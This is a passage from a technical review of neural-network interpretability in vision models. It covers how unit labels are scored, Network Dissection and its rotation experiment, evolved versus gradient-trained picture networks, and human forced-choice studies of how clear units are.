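Gale and colleagues showed that measures of selectivity disagree, but that doesn't settle which to use. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 measures within one framework. Each unit has two lists covering the same images, one of the unit's responses and one recording whether the concept is present. Each measure is a formula that compares the two lists.

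Their introductory example has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit responds to the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | Share of the unit's images that show the concept | Share of the concept's images that activate the unit | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

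Oikarinen and colleagues call the first share recall and the second precision, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's response. Gale and colleagues swap the names. The first share can't separate the right label, "pet", from "animal", and the second can't separate it from "dog", but the IoU can separate it from both.

Two tests generalise the example. The missing-labels test removes the concept's label from a random half of the images that have it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random images until twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too broad. A measure passes if its score drops noticeably in both tests for over 90 per cent of units, on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

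Five of the 18 measures pass: the IoU, the F1-score (which ranks labels in the same order as the IoU), Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against recall. Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit responds to five of 10,000 images and its label applies to exactly those five. Wrongly applying the label to five more images lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, but it lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5.

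This supports Network Dissection's choice of score but not its cut-off, because the tests check whether a score falls when a label gets worse, not how high it should be before a unit counts as a detector. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. They also compared scores on units whose correct label they knew. Correlation was best at ranking right labels above wrong ones, with 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for the IoU. They think the IoU did worse because it turns each response into a yes or no and discards its strength.

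The tests also weaken the evidence from Bau and colleagues' check with crowd workers. The raters saw only images that strongly activated a unit, so they were in effect measuring the first share in the table, which never passed the extra-labels test. Their approval of 71 per cent of labels in AlexNet's fifth layer is therefore no evidence that the units respond to most examples of their concepts.

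### The choice of photographs

A score also depends on the photographs used to calculate it, often called the probe set. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection on a ResNet trained on Places, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, two of the collections that make up Broden. In the final layer before the output, 123 units passed the cut-off with both. Of these, 69 received radically different labels according to the paper's appendix, or 60 according to its main text. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Another was labelled "tent" with ADE20k, with a score of 0.042, and "bus" with Pascal, with a score of 0.279.

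These 69 units may respond to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only seven scored above 0.04 for both, but a concept's rarity in one collection could also keep its score low. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. If they filled less than 4 per cent of each ADE20k image that contains them, they would cover under 0.02 per cent of the collection's pixels, and no unit could score above 0.04 for "dog" there, however well it responded to dogs. So some of the 69 may well respond to both concepts, even though each collection reveals only one.

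Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how many images a reliable score needs. Let $n$ be the number of images in which the unit responds, the concept appears, or both. With $|C|$ candidate concepts, the measured IoU is within

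$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For Broden's 1,197 concepts, 800 such images and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.08, twice Network Dissection's cut-off. This is a worst-case bound for scores on whole images, and actual errors are probably smaller, but it shows that labels for rare concepts rest on thin evidence.

Yan and colleagues also drew 100 random resamples of a probe set and relabelled the units of a ResNet-50 with each one. Network Dissection's labels were fairly consistent across resamples, perhaps because the method uses location within the image. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since resamples of one collection have roughly the same mix of horses and pool tables as the original.

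### Labels in free text

Later methods drop the fixed list of labelled regions. According to *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), MILAN (2022) trains a captioning network on human-written descriptions of units. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to compare a unit's images with a large set of candidate words. Describe-and-Dissect (2025) captions the image regions that activate a unit and uses a language model to summarise the captions.

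These methods don't need outlined photographs and can identify things that Broden lacks, but their labels can be less concrete. In the resampling experiment, CLIP-Dissect's labels varied more than Network Dissection's and included "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues' method can produce a set of labels that contains the right one with a known probability, but only if the right one is among the candidates.

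Another weakness is that the images that strongly activate a unit share more than one feature. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) describes a unit for cartons that gets the label "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. Its method pairs each image that activates the unit with a similar image that doesn't, such as a cat without a carton, and removes what the two have in common before choosing a label. This addresses labels that are too broad, provided the collection contains suitable images for comparison.

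LINE searches for a label by trial and error. A language model proposes a concept, and an image generator draws five pictures of it. The unit's average response to the pictures is the concept's score, which guides the next proposal. After ten rounds, the language model also tries a more general summary. One unit first labeled "pool table" responded more to "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the concepts LINE found were missing from the predefined vocabulary.

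Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.95 for LINE, meaning that a generated picture of a unit's label activates the unit more than a control image does 95 per cent of the time. But a unit that responds to both horses and dogs could score almost perfectly for "horse", because few control images would contain dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this kind of AUC fails the missing-labels test, as do tests with generated images generally. Correlation passes, but it gives much weaker results. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the correlation between a unit's responses and how well photographs match its LINE label averaged 0.081, against 0.033 for CLIP-Dissect. These figures may be too low because the matching is automatic and imperfect.

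Free text also creates a new problem for measuring disentanglement, because a sentence can describe a mixture of concepts as easily as a single one. For example, "horses or dogs" may be an accurate label for a unit that is not disentangled at all.

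## Can equally accurate networks differ in disentanglement?

Equally accurate networks can differ in disentanglement. The original evidence comes from an experiment in which Bau and colleagues linearly mixed the units of one layer in a trained network, then had the rest of the network undo the mixing. The altered network gives the same output as the original for every image, but the mixed layer has 80 per cent fewer unique detectors. The experiment tested an earlier claim that single units deserve no special attention.

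### Units and random directions

A layer of 256 units produces 256 values at each position. These values are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space, where each unit is one axis. Any other direction in this space is a weighted sum of units. You can treat a direction like a unit by computing its value for every image and looking at the images where it is highest.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared units with random directions. For unit $i$, they found the images $x$ that maximise $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's representation of the image and $e_i$ is a vector with 1 in place $i$ and 0 everywhere else. They then replaced $e_i$ with a random vector $v$. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and the top images for one random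 direction shared a loop at the lower left. They also found shared features for both units and random directions in AlexNet, and concluded that the units' axes are no better than random ones for inspecting a representation.

If that is right, a score for single units makes little sense, because you would find a concept in any direction you examined. But Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and didn't score or count anything. They also acknowledged that this kind of analysis covers only a subset of images and doesn't explain what the network does with the rest.

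Bau and colleagues framed the question as two hypotheses. The first, which they call the default assumption, is that recognisable concepts lie along most directions, and the units are just some of those directions. The second is that such directions are rare, and training aligns the units with them. If you replace the units with random directions, the first hypothesis predicts that you will find different concepts but about as many of them, while the second predicts that you will find fewer.

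### Rotating a layer

The experiment used the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. Bau and colleagues filled a 256 by 256 matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution and applied the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which turns the columns into perpendicular vectors of length one. The result is a random rotation $Q$, with every rotation equally likely.

At each position, they multiplied the 256 values by $Q$. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so no information is lost. Each new unit is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones. The squares of its weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size. They then ran Network Dissection on the new units.

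To see why accuracy can't change, write $f(x)$ for the original layer's output and $g$ for everything the network does afterwards, so that the network computes $g(f(x))$. The later part of the rotated network is $g'(r) = g(Q^\top r)$, which first reverses the rotation. Because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix,

$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^\top Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

This holds exactly, for every image. If the next operation is a weighted sum with weights $W$, it can absorb the inverse rotation by using the weights $WQ^\top$ instead, and the network needs no extra step. (AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer feeds a pooling step that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, so there the inverse rotation has to come before the pooling.)

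The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors, as the second hypothesis predicts. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, written $Q^\alpha$ for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Any rotation in many dimensions combines rotations in separate planes, and $Q^\alpha$ turns each plane by $\alpha$ times its full angle. The number of unique detectors fell as $\alpha$ increased.

In the longer paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two more AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version of Places with 365 scene types. Both lost a large share of their detectors. They say the scene network lost more because it had more to begin with.

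They also compared the best original unit for each of five concepts with the best rotated one. For most of the concepts, the original unit was better both on IoU and in how its top images looked. For heads, the rotated unit's top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU across the whole collection was lower. This may be why Szegedy and colleagues, who looked only at top images, saw no difference between units and random directions.

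### A lamp and a wheel, turned by 45 degrees

Suppose a layer has one unit for lamps, with value $a_1$, and one for wheels, with value $a_2$. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units:

$$r_1 = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Suppose also that the next layer computes a score for "bedroom" as $2a_1 - a_2$, so lamps raise the score and wheels lower it. The layer can get the same score from the new units by computing $2.12\,r_1 + 0.71\,r_2$.

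| Position shows | Original units | Rotated units | Score for "bedroom" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a lamp | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 2 |
| a wheel | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1 |
| both | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 1 |
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The first rotated unit's activation rises for lamps and falls for wheels, and is zero when both or neither are present. The second unit responds equally to lamps and wheels, so it has become polysemantic. A person would find either unit harder to describe than the original units, but the score for "bedroom" is the same in every row.

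However, Network Dissection might not detect the change, because a unit that mixes two concepts can still pass the cut-off. If lamps and wheels each cover 12,000 pixels without overlapping, and the second rotated unit marks 2,500 pixels of each, its IoU is 2,500/14,500, or 0.17, for both. The first rotated unit still marks only lamps. Both units pass, and if the second is labelled "wheel" to break the tie, the count of unique detectors stays the same.

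The count falls in AlexNet because a rotation of 256 units mixes many more concepts. If a unit's 5,000 pixels were divided equally among eight concepts of this size, it would have only 625 for each. It needs 654, so it would not count as a detector for any of them. Some of the detectors that survive the rotation may mix fewer concepts, like the second unit in the example, so the 80 per cent fall may understate how much clarity the layer lost.

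### What the rotation proves about accuracy

The algebra shows that suitable later layers exist for the rotated layer, but not that training could find them. To test this, Zhou and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet that classified the 365 scene types with 50.3 per cent accuracy. They reset the remaining layers to random weights and retrained them, once on the original representation and once on a rotated one. Accuracy reached 51.9 per cent with the original and 51.7 per cent with the rotated version. Training therefore works about as well on a rotated layer as on the original, at least when only the later layers are trained.

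Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability is neither an inevitable result of discriminative power nor a prerequisite for it. These are the same finding, because saying that accuracy guarantees disentanglement and saying that accuracy requires it both mean that every accurate network is disentangled. The rotated network is a counterexample to that claim.

Disentanglement does not guarantee accuracy either. When Zhou and colleagues reset AlexNet's later layers, the fifth convolutional layer kept all its detectors, but the network classified images into 365 scene categories only at chance level until they retrained it.

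Bau and colleagues constructed the rotated network by hand, so it doesn't show how accuracy and disentanglement vary among networks that people actually train. Similarly, replacing every variable name in a working program with gibberish would show that a program can run without being readable, but not how often programmers write unreadable code.

The experiment also doesn't show that units are the best directions to examine, because it compares them only with random directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that researchers can often find combinations of units that encode single features even when the units respond to several unrelated things, and learned directions of this kind can outperform single units.

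### Changing one ingredient of training

The networks that Bau and colleagues themselves trained are better evidence about ordinary training. They started with an AlexNet trained on 205 types of scene and made variants, most of which differed from it in only one way.

| Variant | Accuracy | Detectors in the fifth convolutional layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three repeats with new random starting weights | about 50.0% | similar numbers each time |
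| Without dropout | 49.2% | more for textures, fewer for objects |
| With batch normalisation | 50.5% | significantly fewer |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, here in the layers after the convolutional ones. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values during training so that they have a standard mean and spread across a batch of images.

The batch normalisation result is the most useful here because the variant is slightly more accurate than the original network but much less disentangled. The random starting weights probably don't explain the difference, since the repeated training runs all had similar numbers of detectors. So networks that are about equally accurate can differ in disentanglement even when their representations haven't been rotated.

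Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation "whitens" the layer's values, removing differences of scale that would otherwise tie concepts to particular units, and so lets the network rotate its axes freely as it learns. This is an intuition they didn't test. Batch normalisation also doesn't always produce a low score, since ResNet and DenseNet both use it and have the most unique detectors of the architectures in the study.

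The researchers also tried a wider network. They removed the layers after AlexNet's convolutional ones, widened the fifth convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, and connected the average of each unit's map directly to the output. Trained on the 365 scene types, this network was only 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the standard AlexNet but had many more unique detectors.

This comparison is harder to interpret, because the wider network also lacks the usual layers after the convolutional ones, and the count tends to favour wide layers. But that bias can't fully explain the difference, since the number of unique concepts didn't increase significantly when the researchers used 1,024 and 2,048 units. Bau and colleagues suggest that the number may have plateaued because AlexNet can't separate more concepts, or because further concepts don't help it recognise scenes.

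### Architectures and training tasks

Across architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper networks are more interpretable. But the networks also differ in the width of the layer and in many design details, so the ranking is weak evidence for an effect of depth.

The task a network learns also affects disentanglement. With the same architecture, networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet's objects. The researchers explain that a scene consists of several objects, so it helps to detect them separately. The accuracies of the scene and object networks aren't comparable, because the networks choose among different classes.

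Networks can also learn without human labels, through self-supervised learning, in which the training task is built from the data itself. Zhou and colleagues examined 12 such networks, nearly all based on AlexNet, trained on tasks such as putting the pieces of an image in order or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. One that had learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no units for colours, presumably because its input never contained any. By contrast, a ResNet trained to write image captions developed many object detectors, although its only labels were sentences.

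These results suggest that units learn to detect concepts that are useful for the network's training task. If so, the number of detectors depends partly on how well those concepts match the ones labelled in Broden, so this count may favour networks trained on scenes.

Zhou and colleagues also retrained an ImageNet network on Places, and 139 of the 256 units in its fifth convolutional layer kept their concepts. Others changed, including one that switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. The retrained network was almost as accurate as one trained on Places from scratch, and it reached that accuracy sooner. When they retrained a Places network on ImageNet, 135 units kept their concepts, and the number of object detectors slowly declined.

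### Detectors and accuracy on new tasks

The results so far suggest that accuracy and disentanglement are largely unrelated, but another experiment found a positive relation. Bau and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the values from each network's last convolutional layer to recognise 40 human actions, such as gardening and fishing. Classification tended to be more accurate for networks with more unique object detectors. Zhou and colleagues found the same relation on three more image collections, two of scenes and one of objects.

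The correlation is consistent with the rotation experiment. A linear classifier works equally well on a rotated layer, so its accuracy can't come from the clear units themselves. More likely, some kinds of training produce both clear units and useful representations, which is also how Bau and colleagues interpret the correlation.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the networks form two clusters. The supervised networks have many object detectors and high accuracy, and the self-supervised ones have few detectors and low accuracy. Two such clusters produce a positive correlation even if the number of detectors and accuracy are unrelated within each cluster. On action recognition, a ResNet trained on ImageNet produced the most accurate representation, even though it has fewer object detectors than the same architecture trained on Places. Bau and colleagues suggest that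 accuracy also depends on how well a network's concepts suit the new task.

All these networks date from 2017 or earlier. In 2020, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* still described training better-disentangled models as an open problem. A comparison of much newer foundation models followed in 2026.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce practically identical outputs but came about in very different ways. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows everything the network does, and you can display each unit too, as a picture of its values at every pixel.

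The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm changed and recombined the networks that generated them to make the next 15. Users did not have to aim for a particular picture, and over many generations they bred thousands, including pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

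To get the second set, Kumar and colleagues converted each evolved network into an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then randomized its weights and trained it to reproduce the picture by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting all the weights to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps on all the pixels of a 256 by 256 image, the trained network's picture looked identical to the original.

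In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the output. The trained network had the same kinds of unit available, including some that produce a symmetric pattern in a single step.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the apple network, changing one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorts the whole picture. The researchers chose which results to print, but they say the selection is representative, and they published the full set.

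They call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other, as when the apple's stem changes along with its size. It is fractured because the network handles one thing in disconnected pieces, such as the two halves of a symmetric skull. Network Dissection can't detect fracture, because it counts each concept only once, even if several units detect it.

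### Is it only a rotation?

The trained network could be an orderly network seen along the wrong axes, like the rotated AlexNet. Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first re-expressed each layer along its principal components, the perpendicular directions in which its values vary most. The patterns became slightly more orderly but still looked nothing like those in the evolved network. They note that this is only one of many possible changes of axes.

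Their second test doesn't depend on the choice of axes. They picked a random column of weights in a random layer and shifted it along a random direction. If the trained network were just a rotated copy of a disentangled one, these shifts should change the picture in the same orderly ways, because a random direction is still random after a rotation. Shifts in the evolved network kept the skull symmetric and meaningful, while those in the trained network distorted it. This is good evidence that the two networks differ by more than a rotation, unlike the networks Bau and colleagues constructed.

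The study covers only three pictures, and the researchers judged the units by eye, without a score. The networks don't classify anything, and they learn from every pixel they have to draw, so they can't be tested on new images. The choice of pictures may also favour the evolved networks. Each picture came from an evolved network, so a tidy way to draw it was certain to exist, which isn't true of an arbitrary photograph.

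Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, partly because of odd failures. In March 2025, for example, GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. This is a difference in what the model can do, whereas the skull networks matter because their outputs are the same. Such failures could have many causes, and they can't show that a model with no visible failures is disordered inside.

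### Tidier networks by gradient descent

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), an outside group, found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks under the right conditions. They kept the wiring of the evolved networks, reset the other weights and trained them again. The units became partly orderly, many with left-right symmetry, but never as clean as the originals. The researchers also started from a fully connected network, repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer, and retrained the rest. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer patterns. Other pruning methods that kept the same number of weights didn't have this effect. The best number of layers was different for each picture.

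Do and colleagues compute a score by slightly changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, whether the picture still shows a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the answer is yes. It makes the comparison less subjective, but it doesn't measure disentanglement. A weight would count toward the score even if it had almost no effect on the picture or changed the mouth and eyes together.

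In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), which shares two authors with the skull study, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues changed the training objective instead of the wiring. They added a second network that learns to compress and rebuild the first network's unit patterns, and they penalised the first network for patterns the second couldn't rebuild. The penalised network drew almost the same butterfly as one trained normally, but its unit patterns were visibly more regular. This is a better comparison than the one between evolved and trained networks, because both networks learned by gradient descent. But the researchers again judged the patterns by eye, and a regular pattern isn't necessarily one a person could name.

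Such differences can matter once a network has to learn something new. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the skull result as showing that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still respond differently to an intervention. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by training networks further. One example is the function $y = |x|$. A tidy network can compute it as $k|x|$ with $k = 1$, so one weight controls the slope on both sides, while an ordinary trained network can fit the same curve without such a weight.

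The researchers then trained both kinds of network on positive values of $x$ only, first towards a slightly different slope and then back to the original, and repeated this many times. If only $k$ changes in the tidy network, the left side changes with the right side and returns with it. In the ordinary network, each adjustment can disturb the left side in ways that training back to the original slope doesn't undo. The tidy networks forgot substantially less, both here and on the Picbreeder images, but this depended on the new task suiting the network's existing structure. When the new slope was too far from the old one, training could break the tidy network's symmetry as well.

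## What do experiments with people show?

People can usually tell which of two photographs activates a unit more strongly, but they do this no better for recent, accurate networks than for a much older and smaller one. This evidence comes from psychophysics experiments, which measure perception or understanding by how well people perform controlled tasks. These experiments test disentanglement more directly than a labelled dataset does, because disentanglement is defined in terms of concepts that people recognise.

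### Predicting a unit instead of naming it

Matching units to a list of labels measures only indirectly how clear they are to a person. What a unit responds to can be obvious to anyone who looks at its images, even if Broden has no label for it. A unit can also count as a bus detector when nobody could tell from its images what it responds to. The crowd workers who checked Bau and colleagues' labels didn't have to predict how a unit would respond to a new image.

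A person who understands a unit should be able to predict whether it will respond to a new photograph, even if they have no word for the pattern. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with a forced-choice task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit very strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it very weakly on the other. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant chooses the one they think activates the unit more and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

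Borowski and colleagues compared two kinds of reference image for units in GoogLeNet. The natural images were photographs from ImageNet. The synthetic images came from feature visualisation, a popular method in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise the unit's value. Supporters of the method argue that these images show what a unit responds to more precisely than photographs do, so the researchers included the photographs only as a baseline.

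Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did. In a first experiment with ten people, participants chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with photographs as reference images and 82 per cent with synthetic ones. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 91 and 72 per cent. When participants saw only one strongly activating image per unit, the figures fell to 73 and about 65 per cent.

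People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than others. Units that looked especially easy to interpret were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones, and the difference wasn't significant. This suggests that the units researchers pick for publication do not differ greatly from typical units, at least by this measure.

Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best possible performance, so 92 per cent is close to an upper limit. A person who answers correctly knows what separates the unit's strongest images from its weakest, which is much less than knowing when the unit responds. The task also doesn't require a unit to match a single concept. If a unit responds to both horses and dogs, and its reference images show both, a person can easily pick the photograph of a dog. A high score shows that people can predict a unit's responses in this task, which is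 necessary for disentanglement as Bau and colleagues define it, but not sufficient.

### Nine networks

Researchers had reasons to hope that larger networks would have clearer units. Larger networks have more units, so they might not need to store several features in each one. Networks trained on more data also make classification decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the same forced-choice task on 767 units from nine networks. More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit.

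The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs and others from 400 million captioned images. Their accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent.

With natural reference images, people scored about 80 per cent on all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks weren't significant. No network was clearer than GoogLeNet, and people scored lower on ConvNeXt and on the vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches.

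With synthetic images, scores fell as accuracy rose. This is weaker evidence of a decline in clarity, because researchers had developed feature visualisation mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each network, but they couldn't revisit every choice in the method.

They then made the task harder for two of the networks, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and one trained on captioned images. The reference images stayed the same, but the two new photographs came from less extreme parts of the unit's range. In the mildest version, the "strong" photograph still activated the unit more than about 99 per cent of all photographs did. Even then, people did much worse with natural reference images and were close to chance with synthetic ones. Units that were clear in the easy version were not necessarily clear in the harder ones.

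Zimmermann and colleagues think units are unlikely to respond to one thing at the very top of their range and something else just below, which would make the reference images misleading. The units' values tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. People therefore seem to understand only a small part of what a unit does, just as Network Dissection's labels describe only its strongest responses.

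### A program in place of the person

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would require more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced an automated alternative, the Machine Interpretability Score, which estimates how often people would choose correctly for a given unit.

The program uses DreamSim, a function that rates how similar two images look and whose developers tuned it to match human judgements. Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating reference images and $E^-$ the weakly activating ones, and let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two new photographs. Write $s(q, E)$ for the average similarity between a photograph and a set of reference images. The program computes how much more each photograph resembles the strong set than the weak set, and takes the difference:

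$$\Delta = \big[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-)\big] - \big[s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)\big]$$

It converts this into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha \Delta}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly the probability rises, and the researchers set it using 5 per cent of the units that people had judged. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs.

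Suppose the strong photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong set and 0.3 to the weak set, and the weak photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then $\Delta = 0.3 - (-0.1) = 0.4$, which is positive, so the program favours the right answer. If each photograph were equally similar to both sets, $\Delta$ would be zero and $p$ would be 0.5.

The program predicts human results closely. When scores are averaged by network, the program's correlate with people's at 0.98. That comparison seems to include the harder versions of the task, which would spread out the scores and raise the correlation. For single units, the correlation is 0.80. Each unit had only about 30 human answers, so even a perfect predictor would be expected to reach no more than 0.82.

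The researchers also tested the program's predictions about units that nobody had judged yet. From these, they chose the 42 units that the program rated clearest and the 42 it rated least clear in GoogLeNet and in a ResNet-50, then ran the task with 236 people. People did best on the units rated clearest and worst on those rated least clear, with randomly chosen units in between.

The program scored more than 70 million units from 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. Much of the difference between networks came from how many very unclear units they had, since the clearest units scored about the same in every network. People had judged units in only nine of these networks, so the comparison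 depends on the program working equally well on the rest.

A similar pattern appeared within a single network when Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, and scored it after each one. The average score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch and then declined for the rest of training, while accuracy kept improving. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, part of the decline may not be a loss of disentanglement, because a complex concept is harder to recognise from a few reference images than a colour is, even if the unit responds only to that concept.

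### Answers by elimination

In the forced-choice task, a person can sometimes find the right answer without understanding the unit. If all the weakly activating images show corn and one of the new photographs does too, the other photograph must be the right answer, whatever the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues noticed that participants often chose correctly for reasons the researchers couldn't see.

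In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested units from two networks in the nine-network study, a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They replaced each unit's strongly activating images with images from the middle of its ranking, at place 25,000 out of 50,000. People can learn almost nothing about the unit from these images, so anyone who relied on them should score 50 per cent. However, 62 people scored 60.0 per cent on the ResNet and 46 people scored 53.6 per cent on the transformer, both significantly above chance.

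| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score in the original task | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The ResNet scored higher in the original task, but the transformer is further above its own baseline, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. That conclusion depends on simply subtracting the baseline from each score. If people can already answer 60 per cent of the ResNet's trials by elimination, understanding its units can add at most 40 points, compared with 46.4 for the transformer. As a share of what was possible, the gains are almost identical, as the last row shows. The control is a good reason to distrust small differences between networks in this task, but a weak reason to think the transformer's units are clearer.

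The Machine Interpretability Score has the same weakness. In the earlier example, suppose the strong set is uninformative, with a similarity of 0.4 to both photographs. Then $\Delta$ is $(0.4 - 0.3) - (0.4 - 0.45) = 0.15$, which is still positive because the weak photograph resembles the weak set. The score predicts people's answers partly because it can also reach the right answer by elimination. Some of the variation among the 835 networks may therefore come from how easy the wrong answer is to eliminate.

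### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong image to eliminate. They applied these tasks to six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are networks trained on very large datasets as a basis for many later uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text. All four are about the same size as ViT-B.

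The researchers tested directions in each network's representations rather than single units, because single units are often polysemantic. For each network, they found the directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They chose 559 ImageNet photographs from different broad categories and, for each photograph, the three directions that contributed most to the network's classification. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different directions per network.

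For each direction, a person saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and a heatmap of each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image and records how the direction's value changes. The person then did one of two things:

- In the localizability task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the direction to be active.
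- In the semanticity task, they wrote a short description of what the direction represented and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

To score a click, the researchers look up its place in the new photograph's own heatmap. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the corresponding share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{2(1 - p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

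A click on the hottest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5. If 60 per cent of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel at the 90th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.3/0.8, or 0.875.

The plausibility score, computed with a version of CLIP, measures how well a description matches the regions that activate the direction most, and its chance level is about 0.19. The agreement score, computed with a language model that compares sentences, measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same direction are.

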